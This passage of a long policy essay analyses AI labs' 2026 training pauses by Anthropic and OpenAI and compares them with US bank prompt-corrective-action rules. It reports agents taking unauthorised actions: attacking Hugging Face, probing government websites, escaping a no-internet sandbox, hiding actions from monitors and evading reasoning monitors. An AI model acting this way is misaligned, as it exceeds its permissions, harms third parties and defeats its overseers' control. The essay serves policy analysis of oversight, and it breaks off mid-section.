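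Amodei also argued in the essay that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far better subjects, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

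If he is right, a pause in 2023 would have been easy but of little use, and pausing became useful only once it was hard to do. I find this persuasive about research on the models themselves, but less so about the other things people could have done with the time, such as improving security, passing laws and starting slow negotiations with China. It is also a good argument for the original RSP, because if the best time to pause comes late, a company needs to commit itself early. Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment seven months before the essay.

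### What Anthropic says it gave up

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He had listed examples in an October reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. The clearest was the delayed release of Anthropic's first Mythos-class models. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had these models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, it shared them only with selected partners for defensive security work. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" through the delay.

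Anthropic's lead was short. By October it considered a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic was clearly ahead on that one skill for eight months, and it held Mythos back from general sale for about half of that time.

Anthropic began delaying a dangerous model in the same month that it dropped its commitment to hold such models back. This counts against the view that the company could no longer wait, though it was still selling its older models and its revenue was growing extremely fast.

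The cost of Amodei's other examples is harder to estimate. Anthropic refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, clashed with the Department of War, and supported a Californian safety law when regulation was unpopular. Its safeguards against biological misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals cite them to sell their own products. It also gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that these choices were costly but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the revenue it lost, so outsiders cannot check the total.

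Calvin had listed nine complaints of his own. Four concerned the business: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Another was version 3.0 of the RSP, which Amodei defended as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the other matters better, including a letter to Congress about Claude's hacking incidents. He said the four business decisions were ordinary and predated his call for pacing.

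These deals were ordinary, and commercial lock-in usually builds up through ordinary deals. Nobody at Anthropic had to decide against safety to sign a computing contract. But each deal increased the revenue the company would later need, which made any future pause more expensive.

### The statement of 18 November

On 18 November, just before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the withdrawal of the pause commitment. Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark signed the statement, and by 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

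Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of its market debut, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months.

The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably didn't all share one complaint. Their signatures are stronger evidence of lost trust than of any particular danger. The accusation describes Anthropic's strategy mostly accurately, because the company told investors that it must use AI to build better AI or lose to its rivals. The disagreement is over whether the world is safer with Anthropic in that race, and a statement about one company cannot settle that.

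### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic had already paused some training that summer after its agents took unauthorised actions. For several weeks, it stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that most of this training had resumed. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second of the leading labs to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI.

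On 30 November, less than two weeks after the statement, Anthropic announced a broader measure. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Customers kept the models they already had. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

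*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before the announcement, and that they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after it. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors view a pause, especially since rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model was very powerful. Still, the episode counts against the view that a listing would make even a short pause impossible.

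Anthropic also announced a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable, though it can still release the model to customers. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined laws that would slow the whole industry, including a similar wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

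These waits are short compared with the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The delays are small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on an uncertain forecast, but that reason would apply under most forecasts. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, could hardly find words for how inadequate he considered the 14-day offer.

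Amodei still rejected a full stop. He called it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to think otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagreed. He wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, since he thought that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Both men agree that slowing down is useful and that China matters, but they differ mostly on how hard the safety problem is.

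### Rivals or contracts?

Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping the pause commitment all fit competitive pressure better than lock-in, since a lab with no customers could have given the same reasons. But the company might have been reluctant to mention its contracts, so its actions are better evidence than its explanation.

The escape clause is one such piece of evidence, because Anthropic made its promise depend on rivals in October 2024, before nearly all of its revenue growth. The waiting periods are more informative, because Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own but wants a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. Under that law, Anthropic would owe its suppliers the same amount for each week of delay, and only its fear of being overtaken would shrink. This suggests that rivals account for most of the gap between the two figures. The comparison is imperfect, because Amodei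 risks little by proposing a law that Congress may never pass.

Version 3.0 fits the same pattern. Anthropic promised to delay if it was far ahead or if every rival was careful. A delay under those conditions would cost it as much in unused computers as a delay at any other time, but the conditions are so demanding that it may never have to delay.

Lock-in matters more for how long a delay can last. A six-week delay would cost Anthropic a small part of its cash. Several years of slower progress, which Lifland thinks necessary, would mean paying hundreds of billions of dollars for computers it had ordered expecting rapid growth. Anthropic signed many of those contracts in the same year it dropped its promise to pause, so lock-in probably explains why a long pause would be difficult now better than it explains why Anthropic dropped the promise. If Congress imposed a 90-day wait on every lab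 and Anthropic then asked for an exemption, its contracts would become the more likely explanation.

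## OpenAI halts training twice in 2026

OpenAI delayed its own work over safety in 2026 before Anthropic did. It stopped training its most capable models twice between July and October, while ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users went on using it as before. The halts are the strongest evidence that a company with so many users can still pause, but they lasted less than four weeks in total, so they are much weaker evidence that such a company could pause for long.

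### The July halt and the August slowdown

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, stopped the tests involved and disclosed the attack two days later, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from doing research that let them run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

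OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had "temporarily slowed" scaling up its models. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, while smaller runs continued.

OpenAI had slowed down overall and halted some of its work. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) also called this "slowing". *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne, later said that OpenAI had "halted development of its models" in July, which overstates what happened.

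OpenAI's announcement gave no dates for the two weeks, and the company did not answer when Reuters asked when the slowdown had begun. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) put the pause in late July. If that is right, the July attack probably caused the pause, and OpenAI's other stated reason came too late to have caused it.

The other reason was Astra, an unreleased model. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability. That level is defined in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous abilities first published in December 2023. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required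 OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

OpenAI therefore followed its policy once it thought a model might have crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic had replaced its threshold for AI research when it was close to reaching that threshold. But OpenAI was also rewriting its framework by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so a future model may not face the same rule.

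### The second halt

On 20 September an OpenAI agent escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and said it had paused training again.

Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Some reports linked the halt to those incidents, but OpenAI gave the escape of 20 September as the reason in its technical report.

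The second halt covered more of OpenAI's work than the first. OpenAI stopped training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, said that "all inference" with those models had also stopped. Inference means running a trained model, so by Carroll's account OpenAI's own researchers could not use the models at all.

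KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that the suspension lasted 11 days, which means work stopped on the day of the escape, five days before the public heard about it.

| | July halt | August slowdown | September halt |
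| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What stopped | Risky research work, then reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Astra work below the new security standard; the largest planned training run | Training, evaluations and internal use of the most capable models |
| How long | Two weeks for the training | OpenAI gave no end date | 11 days |
| Condition for resuming | Stronger security and monitoring | Safeguards in place and more evidence that the models behave as intended | A tested fix and further attempts to break out |
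| What continued | Other research and customer products | Smaller training runs and customer products | ChatGPT and the API |

OpenAI presented all of these steps as its own choice, and its statements do not mention a board vote. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that the safety committee, which can block releases, oversaw the review of the July attack, but OpenAI did not say whether the committee had asked for a halt. These episodes therefore show what management can do when it wants to pause, but they provide little evidence about whether the committee could force it to.

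#### Whether the halts worked

The September escape happened about a month after OpenAI announced its new safeguards. Under the August rules, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. On 20 September the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

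During the second halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments. After July, it had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging and checking identities. The agents found weaknesses in nearly all of them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. OpenAI patched its systems and restarted training without internet access, which it plans to keep blocking until it considers its safeguards strong enough.

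OpenAI evidently found and fixed real problems in eleven days, but it is less clear whether that was long enough to find most of them. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) described a pilot review from earlier in the year in which the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found, among other flaws, a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

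### Stopping development and stopping service

AI companies serve customers by running finished copies of their models, so OpenAI could stop training its next models while the released ones kept answering questions and earning money. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, noted that the September halt didn't affect ChatGPT or the public API. GPT-4o's users, by contrast, lost their model overnight when OpenAI withdrew it.

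Neither halt gave users a reason to protest or required business customers to rebuild anything, so OpenAI's large user base did not prevent either one.

Halting training threatens future sales instead. Suppose a lab earns $2 billion a month and loses 5% of its remaining customers in every month that a rival's model is clearly better. If the lab is two months ahead, it loses no customers by pausing for two weeks. Once a rival has been ahead for a month, the lab's monthly revenue has fallen by $100 million, and after six months it has fallen by about $530 million. The lab may not know in advance how long it can pause before losing customers, because it can't see how far along its rivals are.

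OpenAI seems to have had some room to pause training. In August, Sam Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The direct costs are hard to add up. OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the July attack at $4 million to $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That is tiny for a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure.

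The lasting burden is probably the new monitoring, which OpenAI estimates uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed budget, a lab would get about a sixth less of that work done (1 − 1/1.2 ≈ 17%), equivalent to stopping it for two months every year, compared with the 25 days the two halts took. OpenAI did not say how much of its work it monitors, so the effect on the whole company could be much smaller. It said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

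### October's results and the November release

OpenAI showed no obvious sign of falling behind afterwards. On 6 October, five days after training resumed, it released hundreds of AI-generated results in mathematics. Later that month its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The 6 October results must have come almost entirely from work done before the second halt, so they show how much capability OpenAI already had. A delay to its next models would not yet have been visible.

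The release of GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November is better evidence, since it came about six weeks after training resumed. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have ranked first without the two halts that summer, but OpenAI still had one of the two highest-ranked models that autumn.

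The release also raised a doubt about the safeguards OpenAI announced in August. Monitors that read a model's reasoning were central to those safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better at evading such monitors in some tests.

OpenAI is still a private company and does not publish quarterly accounts, so any effect on revenue is difficult to see from outside.

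### Restraint, convenience or pressure?

Several facts suggest the halts were sincere. OpenAI acted while it was preparing to sell shares, when slower progress is especially awkward to announce. It also had no public assurance that its closest rival would do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before the August announcement, Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Anthropic had stopped some of its riskier training that summer, but it disclosed this only about two weeks later. In September, OpenAI stopped more work than in July, over an incident it considered less serious, and abandoned the training run involved.

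Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that labs should take "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard. Her approval carries some weight because she has little reason to flatter OpenAI's management.

Others emphasised how little the company had stopped. Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. This criticism is fair, because OpenAI decided when to stop, what to stop and when it had done enough, and it never gave the dates of the first halt.

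A more cynical reading is that OpenAI was responding to politicians. On 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against AI companies that did not slow down. OpenAI announced its slowdown eight days later, and TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) raised the question of how much the threat had influenced the announcement. The threat may well have affected when and how OpenAI made it. But if Kahn's date is right, the training pause began before the threat. OpenAI also stopped the first tests before the public knew about the attack, and in September it apparently stopped training before it disclosed the incidents on government websites.

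Political pressure was also weaker than it looked. After the second halt was announced, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Bad publicity probably mattered more than any particular threat. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it has a commercial reason to halt because it could lose customers as well as goodwill after another serious attack.

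Pressure from staff may have mattered as much. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The company had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had worked on safety. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI and three other AI developers had also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. In November 2023 employees had threatened to leave unless the board reversed its decision to fire Sam Altman. In 2026 at least some employees were more likely to leave if management did nothing, so the company's dependence on its staff now favoured a safety intervention.

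These readings are compatible. OpenAI probably thought its models were unsafe to train without better controls, and it could act on that belief because a few weeks' delay did it little harm and continuing would have looked reckless. The halts don't show what it would do if fixing the problem took a year. Freedman thought the length of such efforts would depend partly on "market pressures", and OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

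### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

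This would address Adler's complaint about ad hoc decisions, because labs would know in advance when they had to stop. It would also reduce competitive pressure if every leading lab took part. Dario Amodei had called for agreed limits in his September essay, but OpenAI added a specific way to measure progress.

The measure, suggested by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For each word in a passage, one looks up the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

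perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum that no lab could go below without showing its safeguards. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and a lab can track it during training.

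Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection seems the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its model this way and still comply. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both identified their reinforcement learning environments as one source of their agents' misbehaviour in 2026, and OpenAI paused this training in July. The limit could therefore encourage the kind of training that most needs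 restraint. Adding tests of what models can do, such as finding software flaws, would help, though labs can game those too.

Competition law is also an obstacle to such agreements, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by September. A government could remove this obstacle by setting the limits itself or by allowing the labs to agree on them.

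A lawful limit that held for a year would also test whether OpenAI could pay for its infrastructure with the models it already had.

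## Bank rules that force early action, and their record

OpenAI and Anthropic set the terms of their own training halts in 2026. American banks have less freedom. When a bank's capital ratio falls below certain levels, the law requires both the bank and its supervisor to act, and at the lowest level the supervisor normally has to close the bank. Congress passed these rules in 1991 because supervisors had spent most of the previous decade keeping insolvent savings banks open.

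### Insolvent savings banks in the 1980s

American savings banks, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and lent the money to home buyers at rates fixed for decades. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. A government fund insured the deposits, so if supervisors closed an insolvent thrift, the fund had to pay depositors whatever the thrift's assets could not cover.

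The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, later published the figures in *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. The last column below shows the estimated cost of each year's failures divided by the failed thrifts' assets.

| Year | Insolvent thrifts still open | Their assets | Insurance fund's reserves | Cost of that year's failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
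| 1980 | 43 | $0.4bn | $6.5bn | 12% of assets |
| 1982 | 415 | $220.0bn | $6.3bn | 7% |
| 1985 | 705 | $358.3bn | $4.6bn | 33% |
| 1988 | 508 | $297.3bn | −$75.0bn | 48% |

The fund was already too small in 1982. At that year's rate of 7%, closing all 415 insolvent thrifts would have cost about $15 billion, more than twice what the fund had. Supervisors relaxed the capital standards instead and hoped lower interest rates would rescue the industry. Rates fell, and the industry as a whole made small profits from 1983 to 1986, but hundreds of thrifts stayed insolvent. Their owners had little left to lose, so some made very risky loans, knowing they would keep any gains and the fund would bear the losses.

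Congress did not deal with the thrift fund's insolvency until August 1989. The fund cost the government over $100 billion, according to the FDIC's *History of the Eighties*. Delay probably explains much of that cost but not all of it, because the early failures came mostly from high interest rates and the later ones from bad loans, which tend to cause larger losses.

Supervisors of ordinary banks were also slow to use their powers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that in about half of them, supervision had neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. Supervisors preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO told Congress that supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72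 cases, and it called for a "tripwire" system that would force them to respond to early signs of trouble.

### Five categories and a deadline

Congress passed a narrower version of that idea, called prompt corrective action, which relies mainly on capital. A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold everything and paid its debts, so losses reduce capital before they reach depositors or the insurance fund.

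The rules compare capital with assets in three ways. The total risk-based ratio counts most kinds of capital and gives riskier assets more weight. The Tier 1 ratio uses the same weighted assets but counts only the most reliable capital, mainly shareholders' equity. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by total assets without any weighting. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the thresholds that applied during the financial crisis:

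| Category | Total risk-based | Tier 1 risk-based | Leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

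A bank must meet the minimums for all three ratios to stay in either of the top two categories. Regulators raised the Tier 1 thresholds in 2013 and added a ratio for common equity, but the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024) still lists the 2% threshold.

A hypothetical bank has $1,000 million in assets and $940 million in debts, mostly deposits, which leaves $60 million in capital. Its risk-weighted assets are $600 million, so it only just counts as well capitalised, and then its borrowers start to default.

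| Losses so far | Capital | Assets | Leverage ratio | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $60m | $1,000m | 6.0% | Well capitalised |
| $12m | $48m | $988m | 4.9% | Adequately capitalised |
| $22m | $38m | $978m | 3.9% | Undercapitalised |
| $32m | $28m | $968m | 2.9% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| $42m | $18m | $958m | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalised |

After the first $12 million of losses, the bank can operate much as before, but it needs permission to take deposits through brokers, which are a quick way to fund growth. When its capital ratio falls to 3.9%, it must produce a plan to restore its capital, and the law restricts its growth in the meantime. At 2.9%, the supervisor must do more, such as making the bank sell new shares, merge or dismiss its managers. At 1.9%, the supervisor must generally close the bank within 90 days, unless the supervisor and the FDIC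 agree that another course would protect the insurance fund better.

On paper, the bank still owns $18 million more than it owes when it closes. Congress intended this, because the fund should lose little or nothing if supervisors close a bank while it is still solvent.

### What happened after 2008

The financial crisis was the first serious test of these rules. GAO found that 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks, and 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund. Only 30, about 5%, were open and out of trouble. Another 25 banks failed without entering those categories.

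All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, only slightly below the 29.1% for banks that bypassed the process. After allowing for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The fund fell from $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 to a deficit of about $21 billion at the end of 2009.

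For the invented bank, a loss of 27.7% would be about $265 million, although its books showed $18 million of capital. A typical failed bank's books must therefore have greatly overstated what its assets would sell for, even allowing for the cost of closing the bank.

Supervisors told GAO that the rules were not meant for such a sudden downturn, and nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. GAO's comparison also leaves out what may be the rules' main benefit. FDIC officials said banks often held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and any bank that survived because of this would not appear among the failures. They also said the 90-day deadline gave buyers time to examine a failing bank, which raised bids. The rules probably helped stop supervisors from leaving insolvent banks open for years, but they did little to make intervention start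 earlier.

### Leading and lagging signals

Bank capital is a lagging signal, meaning it changes after most of the damage has happened, because a loan usually stays on the books at close to its full value until the borrower is in trouble and the bank admits a loss. A leading signal changes early enough for somebody to prevent the damage.

Bad loans were an earlier warning sign. At the end of 2007, they made up 3.2% of assets at the banks that later failed, compared with 1.0% at healthy banks, and most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Loans against commercial property also made up a larger share of all loans at the banks that failed, at 59% in early 2008, compared with 39% at healthy banks.

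Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a supervisory watch list within two years of failing, typically for 631 days. But half of the banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Supervisors did not have to act on the early signals, and the signal that required them to act came too late.

The obvious remedy is to attach compulsory steps to the early signals, although these signals produce more false alarms than later ones. Suppose 2.8% of 8,000 banks will fail within a year, and a trigger catches 80% of them while also flagging 10% of the healthy ones. It would flag 179 failing banks and 778 healthy ones, more than four false alarms for every correct one. The compulsory step should therefore be milder when the signal is less reliable. Closing every bank flagged by this trigger would be intolerable, but suspending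 their dividends and bringing in examiners would be reasonable.

Congress came close to creating such triggers in another part of the 1991 law, which originally called for numerical standards on the quality of a bank's assets and earnings. In 1994, however, Congress gave supervisors wide discretion over how and when to use that part of the law. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that the FDIC had used this power to escalate a concern only three times since January 2018. The Federal Reserve, which supervises many state banks, had not used it that way.

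### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with capital that looked strong. It served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, but accounting rules let the bank leave most of those losses out of its capital because it said it would hold the bonds until they matured. At the end of 2022, its parent company's main capital ratio was 12%, above the average for similar banks.

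Silicon Valley Bank's customers could withdraw their money much faster than its capital ratio could fall. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) reports that over 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured. On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise more capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, nearly three times its capital. The state regulator closed the bank on 10 March, too soon for a 90-day deadline to help. The FDIC later estimated its insurance fund's loss at about $16.1 billion.

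Once again supervisors had seen problems and moved slowly. The bank had 31 open warnings, three times its peers' average, according to regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Supervisors started an enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The Federal Reserve's own review, summarised in its *Key Takeaways*, criticised them for focusing on "the continued accumulation of supporting evidence". Supervision also failed to keep up with the bank's growth. The team for large banks took over in June 2021 but was not fully staffed until August 2022, after the bank had added another $50 billion in assets.

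The early warning signs from 2008 might not have flagged this bank. Its main losses were on bonds, not bad loans, and GAO's 2011 model treated large holdings of securities as a sign of safety because a bank can usually sell them quickly. FDIC officials later objected to new triggers, arguing in part that measures from past crises may not matter in the next one. A trigger based on asset growth would have worked, since the bank's assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, against a median of 33% for its peers. But the right measure is easy to pick in hindsight, so using several different measures is safer than relying on one.

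#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Neither Congress nor the regulators have added a mandatory trigger based on early warning signs. A law passed after the financial crisis required the Federal Reserve to create early-intervention standards for large banks. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule in 2012 but never finished it. GAO noted that Congress had not acted on GAO's 2024 recommendation as of February 2026, and that in August the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures for escalating concerns.

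Regulators have meanwhile loosened some capital rules. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve announced lower leverage requirements for the largest banks (Federal Reserve, 2025). In April 2026 regulators also lowered the simplified ratio that many banks with less than $10 billion in assets can choose to follow, from 9% to 8%. They doubled the grace period for banks that fall below it to four quarters, according to Orrick's *Prudential regulators finalize Community Bank Leverage Ratio modifications* (2026). A bank above the new ratio counts as well capitalised. The change is modest, because 8% is still well above the ordinary 5% leverage threshold.

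A change to supervision may matter more. The law firm Cooley reports in *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* that two federal regulators have made it harder for examiners to issue formal early warnings. That should reduce false alarms but could also delay the response to another fast-growing bank.

### What other organisations could copy

The compulsory steps are the part of the bank rules most worth copying. Bank supervisors hesitated even though they had legal powers and often more than a year's warning. Managers at an AI company are likely to hesitate more, because they would be giving up revenue.

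An outside enforcer helps because it does not depend on the company's growth. The FDIC also has a financial reason to act early, since delay adds to the losses its fund must cover. But an enforcer needs enough money to act, as the thrift fund's experience showed. AI labs have no such enforcer. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust are part of the companies' own structures, and the outside evaluators that labs have started to let in cannot order a halt.

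The FDIC can also close a bank without abandoning its customers, because it usually transfers their deposits to another bank. OpenAI did something similar, more slowly, when it moved most users to newer models before retiring GPT-4o.

Capital ratios would not work as a measure of AI danger. The danger at a bank is mostly that it loses money, which supervisors can measure in dollars and owners can often fix by putting in more. Nobody has agreed on a unit for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developers' control. GAO could also test its warning signs against 295 bank failures, while AI has had no comparable series of disasters. Thresholds for AI will therefore depend more on judgement, which makes them easier to move when they become inconvenient.

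Financial measures are the right way to assess whether a lab can still afford to intervene. Its cash, fixed payments and dependence on a single product are as easy to measure as a bank's capital. Its growth rate should be measured too, because a lab that is expanding quickly can sign several years of computing contracts before anyone has checked whether it could survive a pause.

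## Early-warning triggers an AI lab could adopt

A trigger is a measurable condition, set in advance, that obliges named people to act once a company meets it. The law imposes triggers on American banks, but an AI lab could adopt its own. It would need danger triggers, which concern the technology and are met when, for example, a model gains a dangerous ability or an agent breaks into another company's computers. It would also need lock-in triggers, which are met when the company is about to lose the ability to respond to a danger.

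Labs have concentrated on danger triggers. By March 2026, 11 other companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Williams and Freund. But a lab can follow such a framework only while it can financially afford to. Lock-in triggers are meant to protect that ability, and most use figures a finance department already has.

### Why danger triggers are hard to read

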